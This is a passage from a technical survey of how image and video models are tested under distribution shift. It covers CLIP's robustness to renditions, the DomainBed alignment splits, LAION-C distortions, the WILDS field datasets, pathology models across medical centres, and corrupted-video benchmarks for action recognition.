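| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web images. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so general weakness doesn't explain its low score on renditions. Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions more than restored the lost accuracy. Most of CLIP's robustness to drawings therefore depends on having drawings in its training data. Without them, its effective robustness is much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers.

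This also explains why removing close matches had so little effect. The team ran their classifiers on the training set that had been pruned for all the ImageNet tests at once, and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

On most rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on random images. Adding more photographs didn't close this gap for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. The researchers expect the same for larger datasets, but they had too few clean images to check.

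Mixing photographs and renditions had uneven effects. A model trained on many photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over. The best mixing ratio is unclear. The paper's text gives it as one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives it as one to three renditions per photograph, and these ranges overlap only at equal shares.

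Several details limit these conclusions. In a separate test sample, 95% of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were in fact natural, so LAION-Natural may still contain some drawings. Without them, the score could be even lower than 17.8%. The researchers didn't control which objects appear in each dataset, so objects that people draw more often than they photograph may be rare in LAION-Natural. Random LAION images also include ambiguous pictures, which probably help with renditions.

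The result also applies to only part of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all kinds of images, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's advantage on these test sets. Training photographs taken from odd viewpoints might explain it, but that category is hard to define well enough to remove.

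### Dividing DomainBed by how well CLIP matches image and label

Contamination also affects domain generalization experiments that start from CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found exact duplicates of test images in LAION-400M. They also found that the held-out domains of PACS resembled their closest LAION images more than they resembled the domains used for fine-tuning.

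Similarity to a pretraining image predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly. A better predictor was the alignment score, which measures how well the pretrained model already matches an image I with a text T that contains the correct label, such as "A photo of a dog":

score(I,T) = f_I(I)·f_T(T) / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖)

Here f_I and f_T are the image and text networks of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, before any fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues calculated this score for every image in VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, and used three cut-offs:

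- Below 0.15, they discarded the image, because manual checks had found too many wrong labels in this range. This removed 12.4% of VLCS and 7.6% of DomainNet.
- From 0.15 to 0.21, the image went into DomainBed-OOP, for "out-of-pretraining".
- From 0.21 to 0.40, it went into DomainBed-IP, for "in-pretraining".
- Above 0.40, they discarded it, because such images often contain the written name of the object and CLIP can read text. This removed at most 0.15% of any dataset.

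The researchers fine-tuned OpenCLIP on the complete training domains and divided only the test images. They averaged the results over the five datasets. CLIPood, a 2023 method, averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models and also uses class names during fine-tuning. MPA averages weights over the course of training, much as SWAD does.

| Method | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP |
|---|---|---|
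| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scores 6.3 points below a model that also trained on the target domain when the images are well aligned (DomainBed-IP), and 18.7 points below it when they are poorly aligned (DomainBed-OOP). Much of the shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap images. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scores 19.9%, compared with 83.2% after training on the target domain. Averaged over the other four datasets, the shortfall is 0.4 points on DomainBed-IP and 7.6 on DomainBed-OOP.

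Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones. Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 with MPA averaged 28.0% on the complete datasets, compared with 73.6% for the pretrained CLIP network, though the two architectures also differ. Fine-tuning still helped on poorly aligned images, where CLIPood gained 9.0 points over the original model, compared with 5.7 on well-aligned images. In PACS, it corrected 62 of the original model's 160 errors on poorly aligned images and introduced 15 new ones. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 errors and introduced 179.

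The split selects the images that are hard for CLIP, whatever the reason, although the names of the two sets suggest that they depend on what the pretraining data contained. Images with small objects tend to score low, except in Terra Incognita, and so do images whose labels make poor captions. Images labeled "person" make up much of the poorly aligned part of PACS and VLCS, perhaps because few people write "a photo of a person" under a picture. Low accuracy on the low-scoring images is therefore partly a result of how they were chosen.

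The model trained on the target domain scores 15.2 points lower on the images that OpenCLIP aligned poorly than on those it aligned well, although neither set contains an unfamiliar domain for that model. CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower. As a rough estimate, more than half of its drop may therefore come from images that are hard even with training on the target domain. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, also does much worse on the poorly aligned images. With MIRO and MPA, it scored 87.4% on the well-aligned part of Office-Home and 58.9% on the rest.

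When Teterwak and colleagues instead split the images by their similarity to LAION images, the difference was much smaller. Accuracy averaged 76.2% on the more similar images and 69.9% on the others, and on VLCS the less similar images were slightly easier. They call the 0.21 cut-off "somewhat subjective" and published the scores so that others can choose their own. DomainBed-OOP is useful for testing whether fine-tuning helps where CLIP is weak, but a low score on it isn't evidence that the images were new.

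### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to avoid contamination is to make images that hardly anybody would post online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C* because LAION already contains the blur, noise and compression damage that ImageNet-C tests. They took 273 photographs from ImageNet's validation set for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six artificial distortions at five strengths each, which gave 131,040 images.

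Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024 that answer in text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave both general-purpose models the same 100 photographs per class in every distorted version. They also tested 19 students in a laboratory on 600 images each, for a total of 11,400 trials. Students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons.

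The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths. The best-model column shows the highest score for each distortion among 16 vision models with detailed results.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured strokes | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 55.3% |
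| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches from other photographs | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 35.7% |

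The best single model over all six distortions was EVA, a large vision transformer, which scored 67.5%. The best people averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people had been far ahead a few years earlier.

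The comparison supports this for brief viewing. But each student appears to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" score of 55.2% must combine several people's scores, and only about six people saw each distortion. The students also had little practice, and the warm-up used other distortions. The best human score might be higher with more time or more participants.

A model can also score higher than people without being better at recognizing the object. At the highest strength, the shapes cover 93% of the object on average and the stickers cover 92%, so a correct answer may be based on the visible background. Models and people tended to fail on different images, with an error consistency of at most about 0.45.

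### Whether LAION-C is new, solvable and relevant

A test can be hard because the images are unfamiliar or because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to recognize them. To check whether enough information remained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 88.2% to 97.8% on checkerboards. Most of the images therefore contain enough information to be classified, though perhaps from cues that a person wouldn't use. At the highest distortion strength, the fine-tuned model still classified only 47.7% of the mosaics correctly.

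The scores for geometric shapes and stickers are less certain because two tables in the paper disagree. One gives ViT-H an accuracy of 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers before fine-tuning. The other lists scores by distortion strength, and these average about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers. A tester who needs these two distortions should run the models again.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. They easily found web images like those in ImageNet-C by searching LAION for the names of the corruptions. The models also found LAION-C harder, even when ImageNet-C was reduced to the same 16 classes. Finally, they compared the image features of each test set with those of LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID):

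FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the means and covariances match. It was about 70 between LAION-C and LAION, and about 40 between ImageNet-C and LAION.

The difficulty of test images is weak evidence that they are new to the model. Li and colleagues set the highest distortion strength in LAION-C so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The benchmark would therefore be hard even if similar images were common on the web. An almost black photograph is also hard to label, even though dark images are not new to models.

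The FID is better evidence because it compares the images directly. But it describes whole collections, so a few hundred thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of images would hardly change it. Some such images surely exist, since photo mosaics are a popular art form and the code for the glitch effect was inspired by a public tool. The training method can also prepare a model for a distortion. EVA learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which may have helped it recognize objects behind shapes and stickers. Searching for the training image closest to each distorted picture would give more convincing evidence than either measure.

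It is also unclear what a LAION-C score predicts. Distortions such as mosaics and stickers rarely appear in ordinary camera images, and earlier results on ImageNet classifiers showed that robustness to artificial corruptions does not reliably predict robustness to many natural shifts. Li and colleagues defend the distortions as a stand-in for unexpected input and as a test of specific abilities, such as recognizing a partly hidden object. That makes LAION-C a reasonable stress test, but its scores do not estimate a model's accuracy in a factory or hospital.

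LAION-C ranks models somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the two tests rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. LAION-C will become less useful as an unfamiliar test if developers add its distortions to their training data, which Li and colleagues ask them not to do.

### If the training data can be searched

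A tester with access to the pretraining images, or to an index of them, can measure contamination directly:

1. Convert the test images and training images to vectors with the same image encoder, and find the closest training image to each test image. For hundreds of millions of images, an approximate search is enough.
2. Look at the closest pairs and remove test images with near-duplicates. Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team used a distance of 0.05 between vectors as their limit, but the right limit depends on the encoder.
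3. Group the remaining test images by similarity and calculate accuracy for each group. A steep rise suggests that familiarity contributes to the score. Compare the result with a model trained on other data, because the similar images may also be easier.
4. Estimate how common the test style is in training by labelling a random sample. If none of 1,000 training images is a sketch, the true share is probably below 0.3%, but in a collection of 200 million that could still mean 600,000 sketches. A classifier trained on hand-labelled images can search for the rest.
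5. If the decision is important enough, train two small models on equally large datasets, one with the style and one without. The loss was similar at 4 million and 57 million images in the LAION-Natural experiments, so a small pair may be informative. Those experiments took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for some 28 models, or nearly 290 hours per model on average.

A tester who skips step 5 knows how familiar the images are to the model, but not how much its accuracy depends on that familiarity. Removing duplicates isn't enough to show that a style is new to the model.

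### If the training data is private

Most users of a commercial model can't search its training data. They can't prove that a style is new to it, but they can make familiarity less likely and limit what they claim:

1. Assume that the model has trained on public test sets and on any style that is common on the web. An open collection such as LAION can serve as a rough guide. If a style is common there, it is probably common in the private data too, but failing to find it there proves little.
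2. Collect unpublished images, preferably after the model's training data ends. This rules out copies of the test images, though not other images in the same style.
3. Choose the condition from the intended use, such as a new sensor or an unusual viewpoint, and photograph the same objects under ordinary conditions as well. The difference between the two scores then depends less on which objects are in the test.
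4. If a more unfamiliar test is necessary, design a distortion and keep its details private. Ask several people to label the images, and fine-tune an open model on other images with the same distortion. If both fail, the distortion has probably removed too much information.
5. Run a model with known training data, such as an ImageNet classifier, on the same images. If only the web-trained model does well, familiarity remains a possible explanation, along with better features.
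6. Check whether the provider may keep the submitted images for training. If so, use new images for the next version of the model.
7. Report the result as accuracy on the images tested, for example "82% on our unpublished sketches". Don't describe it as accuracy on an unseen domain unless there is evidence about the training data.

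## Testing on data from cameras, hospitals and satellites

The shifts in WILDS occur in practice, unlike the distortions in LAION-C. Six of its ten datasets consist of images: photographs of wildlife and wheat fields, images of tissue and cells, and two kinds of satellite image. The other four contain text, code or molecules.

### How field data becomes a test

Koh and colleagues selected the datasets with experts who work with such data and applied three criteria:

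- The shift substantially lowers the performance of ordinary models.
- The split and the metric match a real situation, such as that of an ecologist who trains a model on existing cameras and then installs new ones.
- The training data give a model some chance of learning to cope. Every dataset has several training domains, and each example carries a domain label.

A random split would put photographs from the same camera, taken seconds apart, into both training and test sets. WILDS assigns whole sources to one side or the other. In iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs, the parts are:

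| Part | Source | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 camera traps | 129,809 | Training the model |
| ID validation | The same cameras on other days | 7,314 | Checking progress on familiar cameras |
| ID test | The same cameras on yet other days | 8,154 | ID score |
| OOD validation | 32 other cameras | 14,961 | Choosing hyperparameters and when to stop training |
| OOD test | 48 other cameras | 42,791 | OOD score |

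The OOD validation set lets a tester choose a model on unfamiliar sources without using labels from the test sources, as oracle selection does. Koh and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy at the Camelyon17 test hospital when they chose on the OOD validation set, compared with 65.8% when they chose on the ID validation set. The gain was 1.2 points on iWildCam and smaller on the other datasets. In DomainBed, by contrast, training-domain validation did better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. The results may differ because most WILDS datasets have many more domains, and these resemble each other more than cartoons resemble photographs.

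### The six image datasets

The scores below are for ERM, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Metric | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 323 camera traps | 203,029 | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | 51 experimental batches | 125,510 | Average accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| GlobalWheat | 47 imaging sessions | 6,515 | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
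| FMoW | 16 years × 5 regions | 523,846 | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | 23 countries × urban or rural | 19,669 | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |

**iWildCam** has 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and covers about 35% of the images. The metric is macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones:

F1_c = 2 P_c R_c / (P_c + R_c), and macro F1 is the average of F1_c over the classes

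P_c is the share of the model's predictions of class c that are correct, and R_c is the share of images of class c that it labels correctly. A model that always predicted "empty" would have an accuracy of about 35%, but its macro F1 would be about 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 100 if all 182 classes occurred in the test. On new cameras, average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, while macro F1 fell by 16 points. Endangered species are rare by definition, so an ecologist would care more about macro F1.

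**Camelyon17** contains images of small squares of lymph node tissue, and the model has to detect whether the centre of each square contains a tumour, which is true of half of them. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth supplies the OOD validation set. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test set because its images looked the most different, so the test is harder than a typical change of hospital.

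**RxRx1** contains microscope images of human cells. The laboratory either left the cells untreated or treated them with one of 1,138 molecules that suppress particular genes, and the model must identify the treatment. The same experiment looks different from batch to batch because of small changes in temperature or reagents. The best entrants in an earlier competition on the original data reached almost perfect accuracy. Their scores aren't comparable with the 29.9% here because they had extra labels and exploited the fixed layout of the experiments.

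In **GlobalWheat**, the model draws a box around each head of wheat. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, is at least 0.5. Accuracy on an image is

TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of heads found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false boxes. A model that finds 30 of 40 heads and draws 10 false boxes scores 30/50, or 60%. If an image has no wheat heads, a single false box lowers its score from 100% to 0%, and in one small Australian session 88% of the images were empty. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia.

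**PovertyMap** pairs satellite images of African villages with a wealth index from household surveys. Its official score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth within urban areas or within rural areas, whichever is lower, because a model can reach a high overall correlation largely by telling towns from countryside. In tests on new countries, this score fell from 0.57 to 0.45 when the ID images came from the training countries, while the overall correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. The 0.60 in the table comes from a different comparison, which keeps the test countries fixed. Some signs of wealth may also differ between countries. A metal roof indicates wealth in Kenya and Uganda, but it may not elsewhere.

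### A failure hidden by the average

In FMoW, a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. The collection has 523,846 images, but the official splits use only 141,696. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, though both sets cover the same five regions.

An ERM model averaged 59.7% on held-out images from the training years and 53.0% on the later ones. A tester with only these two numbers would conclude that accuracy declines slowly with time. The results by region are very different:

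| Test images | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 69.1% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.9% |
| 2016 and later | 32.3% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 59.1% |

Africa lost almost 37 points, and no other region lost more than 11. The average hardly reflects this because few of the test images are African, roughly a tenth if one works backwards from the accuracies. (The 55.3% and 32.8% that Koh and colleagues give as their opening example differ slightly from these detailed results.)

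A test by region on old images would not have revealed the problem either, since Africa was then one of the two best regions, and the failure appeared only when year and region changed together. Koh and colleagues suspect that infrastructure changed more in Africa than in other regions, and they found a different mix of building types there, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also had few. An aid agency that uses such a model in Africa needs to know how accurate it is there, so WILDS ranks models on this dataset by worst-group accuracy.

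### Keeping the test images equally difficult

The usual test compares a model's performance on held-out images from its training sources with its performance on images from new sources. The gap reflects both the shift and any difference in how hard the images are. Densely packed wheat heads, for example, are harder to separate no matter where the training images came from.

Koh and colleagues therefore prefer a mixed-to-test comparison. They replace part of the training set with images from the test sources, keep its size constant, and test both models on the same remaining images. Writing s(A, B) for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B, the usual gap splits into two parts:

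s(old, old) − s(old, new) = [s(old, old) − s(mixed, new)] + [s(mixed, new) − s(old, new)]

The first bracket is roughly the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of the shift. On GlobalWheat, the ordinary model scored 77.1% on the European images and 49.6% on the new regions, where the mixed model scored 63.3%. Difficulty therefore accounts for 13.8 points of the 27.5-point gap and the shift for 13.7, or only about half. The split is approximate because the mixed model trains on both old and new regions, and might do better on the new ones if it trained on them alone.

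Scores varied widely between sessions. At one American site, where leaves hid many heads, even the mixed model scored only 34.7% in one session. At a Canadian site, the mixed model scored 78.3% and the ordinary one 77.1%, so the shift lowered the ordinary model's score very little.

A difference in difficulty between test sets can also hide part of a drop in accuracy. On RxRx1, the usual comparison gave a gap of 6.0 points, with 35.9% on the ID test set and 29.9% on the new batches. But the mixed model reached 39.8% on the new batches, so the true gap was 9.9 points. The ID test set was harder because it contained slightly more of a rare cell type on which models do badly.

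For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues used only the usual comparison, reasoning that random assignment should make the two sets of cameras equally difficult. This is only approximately true, since macro F1 was 37.4 on the 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras, while average accuracy was higher on the test cameras (71.6%, compared with 62.7%). A gap of 16 points is probably too large to be due to chance in how the cameras were assigned, but its exact size is uncertain.

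Testers should also check how close the ID images are to the training images. Camelyon17's ID validation squares come from the same 30 slides as its training squares, and neighbouring squares overlap at the edges. The ID score is therefore accuracy on other parts of the training slides, which are easier to classify than slides from new patients at the same hospitals. When Koh and colleagues added one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This rise is better evidence that the shift lowers accuracy than the comparison with the ID score of 93.2%.

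### The spread between random seeds on Camelyon17

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Koh and colleagues trained the same network on Camelyon17 with ten seeds, and its accuracy at the test hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two runs of the same method could easily score 64% and 77%.

When Koh and colleagues selected networks using validation images from the training hospitals, average accuracy at those hospitals was 98.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. At the test hospital, the standard deviation was 4.9 points. Accuracy at the separate validation hospital didn't predict which networks would do well at the test hospital either. Some networks were accurate at every hospital, but testers had no reliable way to pick them in advance.

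For n runs, the standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √n. Here it is 2.0 points with ten runs and would be 3.7 with three. Ten runs are still too few to tell whether ERM, at 70.3%, is better than group DRO, at 68.4%, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. CORAL is clearly worse, at 59.5%. WILDS specifies ten seeds for this dataset and three for most of the others.

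Running more seeds doesn't show how much accuracy varies between hospitals. The same networks averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital, nearly 15 points more than at the test hospital. Part of that gap comes from choosing the networks on the validation images, but one test hospital isn't enough to tell how a model would do at a sixth hospital.

### Shifts that caused no drop

Koh and colleagues also examined several datasets but left them out, mostly because the shift reduced performance little. On BDD100K, a dataset of images taken from cars, they trained networks to detect which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, were present. A model trained on images from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. When about half the training images were taken in daytime, accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images taken outside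 daytime.

The second result doesn't show that darkness is harmless, because night images were common in training and the two test sets may differ in difficulty. The effect of darkness can also depend on the task. Earlier studies had found that detection and segmentation on the same dataset got worse outside daytime. Koh and colleagues suggest that tail lights are enough to recognize that a car is present, but that drawing an accurate box around it at night is harder.

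Changes in product reviews over time had little effect on accuracy. A model trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 predicted the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2018 with 76.0% accuracy. Training on the later years instead raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in any year.

In records of police stops in New York, a model's accuracy at predicting whether a pedestrian carried a weapon differed widely between racial groups and locations. Training that focused on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the differences. The model did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so a lack of data wasn't the cause. A tester who attributed the gap to distribution shift might have collected more data, but this wouldn't have closed it. Koh and colleagues think the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and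 they oppose the use of such models.

A visible change in the images is a reason to test a model, but it is not evidence that the model will perform worse. The performance drops in WILDS are not typical, either. WILDS contains datasets chosen for their large drops, so the average across them overestimates how much performance a model usually loses when it is used in a new place.

### Pretrained models on iWildCam and FMoW

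The WILDS baselines are ResNets and DenseNets from before 2021, while more recent studies often start from CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP's zero-shot scores are low on both the camera-trap and satellite datasets, and that fine-tuning raises them substantially. CLIP did well on Office-Home without fine-tuning. Web pretraining seems to help much less with camera traps and satellite images, so these tasks still need labelled field data.

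In the same study, WiSE-FT did well on ID images but improved OOD results less. The study's own method guides fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks features down into simpler components. This method had the highest OOD macro F1 on iWildCam and the highest OOD worst-group accuracy on FMoW.

Published scores on these datasets are often not comparable:

- On FMoW, the sparse autoencoder study gives average accuracy for ID images and worst-group accuracy for OOD images. Subtracting one from the other mixes the effect of time with the differences between regions.
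- *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports top-1 accuracy on iWildCam instead of macro F1. It describes an FMoW training set of over 340,000 images from 45 countries and a test on 17 other countries. The official training set has 76,863 images, and the official split is by year and keeps every region in training.
- *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* uses macro F1 and the official iWildCam parts, but a lighter set-up than the official high-resolution one. It presents its scores as a comparison between related methods, not as results to set beside the WILDS leaderboard.

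Another problem is that current wildlife models may have been trained on iWildCam's photographs, which come from a public collection of the Wildlife Conservation Society. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) evaluates DeepFaune-SSA, a species classifier whose training data include the Society's images, so iWildCam would probably not be new to it. The study excluded that collection and tested on three others that were not used in training, including 10,803 images from the Kenyan savanna and 9,272 from the Namibian desert. It used at most 1,000 images per class from each collection so that common animals wouldn't dominate.

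The study also searched for test images copied from the training set. No files were identical, but a search for similar-looking images found 7,042 possible near-duplicates. A pixel comparison and a check by eye showed that none were real near-duplicates. Fixed cameras tend to produce similar-looking images, so automatically deleting every candidate would have removed thousands of valid images.

### Pathology models across medical centres

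The Camelyon17 baseline was trained on data from three hospitals. Newer pathology systems often build on foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images so that others can reuse their features for particular diagnoses. So far, these models have reduced the differences between hospitals but not removed them, despite their more varied training data.

De Jong and colleagues examined ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and their features grouped images more by centre than by biology. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model.

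This affects diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues traced errors in classifying cancer types to images of other classes from the same centre. If most of a centre's training images show one type of cancer, the shared staining can make a new image of another type from that centre look more like the first type.

Their robustness index measures how strongly a model's features reflect biology relative to the medical centre an image came from. Roughly, it takes the images whose features are closest to a given image's and compares how often they share its tissue or cancer type with how often they share its centre. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a later benchmark that applies such an index to three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. One of the three comes from the Camelyon challenges, which also supplied the slides for Camelyon17.

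*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarizes an evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which the robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (ρ = 0.692). Standardizing the stain colours and correcting the features for each centre did not eliminate drops in performance between centres. These scores aren't comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues, whose index can exceed 1.0. Of their ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1.0.

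*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the index on PathoROB for every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. Scores converged towards about 0.9, so the models that started lowest tended to gain the most. On TCGA, a large public cancer archive, an image's nearest neighbours shared its class slightly less often after fine-tuning.

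PathoROB covers 34 centres, so it tests models much more broadly than a single test hospital would. But its index measures a model's features rather than its diagnoses, so a model can score better without becoming more accurate at a new hospital. Some models may also have trained on images from TCGA, which would mean they had already seen part of the test. A hospital that wants to adopt such a model still needs to know the model's accuracy on slides from its own laboratory, preferably reported separately for each scanner.

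## Testing action recognition

A model for action recognition assigns a short video to one of a fixed list of actions, such as "drinking" or "opening a door". Video complicates testing in two ways that photographs do not. Some actions differ only in the order of events. For example, a video of somebody opening a drawer, played backwards, looks like somebody closing it. A model can also infer the action from the setting. A model that labels a video "swimming" because it shows a pool can be right without recognizing any movement, but it may fail when a person swims somewhere else.

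### From frames to a score

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, compared six networks that take in between 8 and 32 frames at a time, far fewer than a ten-second video contains. A tester therefore samples one or more clips from each video, runs the network on every clip and usually averages the scores for each class. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, as for photographs. Schiappa and colleagues used these settings:

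| Dataset | Videos | Classes | Clips per test video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | about 300,000 | 400 | 10 |
| Something-Something V2 (SSv2) | 220,847 | 174 | 1, with frames from the whole video |
| UCF101 | about 13,000 | 101 | 5 |
| HMDB51 | about 7,000 | 51 | 5 |

SSv2 shows people doing simple things with everyday objects, and many of its classes are opposites of each other. The other three datasets cover a wider range of activities, many of which have a typical setting.

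### Corrupted video

Schiappa and colleagues extended the scheme of ImageNet-C to video. They altered every test video in 18 ways, each at five severities, which gives 90 versions of each video. They added noise, blur and compression, imitated a tilted or shaking camera, and changed the timing by altering the frame rate, reversing the video, freezing frames, and shuffling frames or whole segments. The resulting benchmarks are Kinetics400-P, with about 1.6 million altered videos, and SSv2-P, with about 2.2 million.

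They report two scores, with A for accuracy in percent:

absolute robustness = 1 − (A_clean − A_altered)/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A_clean − A_altered)/A_clean

If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, its absolute score is 0.85 and its relative score, the share of its original accuracy that it keeps, is 0.75. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for a different measure. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over severities, for two convolutional networks (SlowFast and X3D) and a transformer (TimeSformer).

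| Alteration | SlowFast, Kinetics | X3D, Kinetics | TimeSformer, Kinetics | SlowFast, SSv2 | X3D, SSv2 | TimeSformer, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36 | 29 | 13 | 49 | 20 | 22 |
| Blur | 20 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Compression | 9 | 10 | 6 | 33 | 14 | 15 |
| Camera motion | 14 | 12 | 5 | 26 | 20 | 12 |
| Timing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 23 | 11 |

Schiappa and colleagues conclude that transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks, but the advantage depends on the dataset and on pretraining. On Kinetics, the transformer MViT lost only 7 points of accuracy to noise. On SSv2, the convolutional network X3D lost fewer points than the transformer TimeSformer to noise, blur and compression. When trained only on UCF101, MViT kept 55% of its accuracy under camera motion, while the convolutional network R3D kept 74%. After pretraining on Kinetics, MViT kept 89% and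 R3D 76%.

Reversing the video lowered the scores of the six networks by 3 to 6 points on Kinetics, and those of the four networks tested on SSv2 by 30 to 49 points. A good Kinetics score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the order of events. The SSv2 figure makes the failure look worse than it is, though. A reversed video of somebody opening a box shows somebody closing it, but the label doesn't change, so a model that answers "closing" is marked wrong. Freezing frames is a fairer test, and it lowered SlowFast's score on SSv2 by 32 points and TimeSformer's by 14.

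The effect of a tilted camera also depends on the dataset. On Kinetics, the convolutional network I3D lost 25 points when every frame had the same tilt and 5 when each frame had a random tilt. On SSv2, it lost 16 points with the same tilt and 44 with random tilts. Random tilts probably leave some frames nearly upright, which is enough to recognize a setting, but they disrupt the movement from frame to frame.

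To test natural shifts, Schiappa and colleagues built UCF101-DS from YouTube videos of 47 UCF101 actions in unusual conditions, such as at night, underwater, in costume or in slow motion. MViT usually did better than a convolutional ResNet50, especially when actors were hidden or scenes were new, but ResNet50 did better when playback speed or the actors' ages changed. Training on corrupted videos helped ResNet50 but not MViT.

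The 4,708 clips in UCF101-DS come from 536 videos, and clips from the same video tend to share a setting and an actor. The groups for age and ethnicity have about 50 clips each. Even if the clips were independent, the margin of error at 50% accuracy would be 14 percentage points, so the dataset can't reliably show whether a model works equally well for different groups of people.

### Removing the scene

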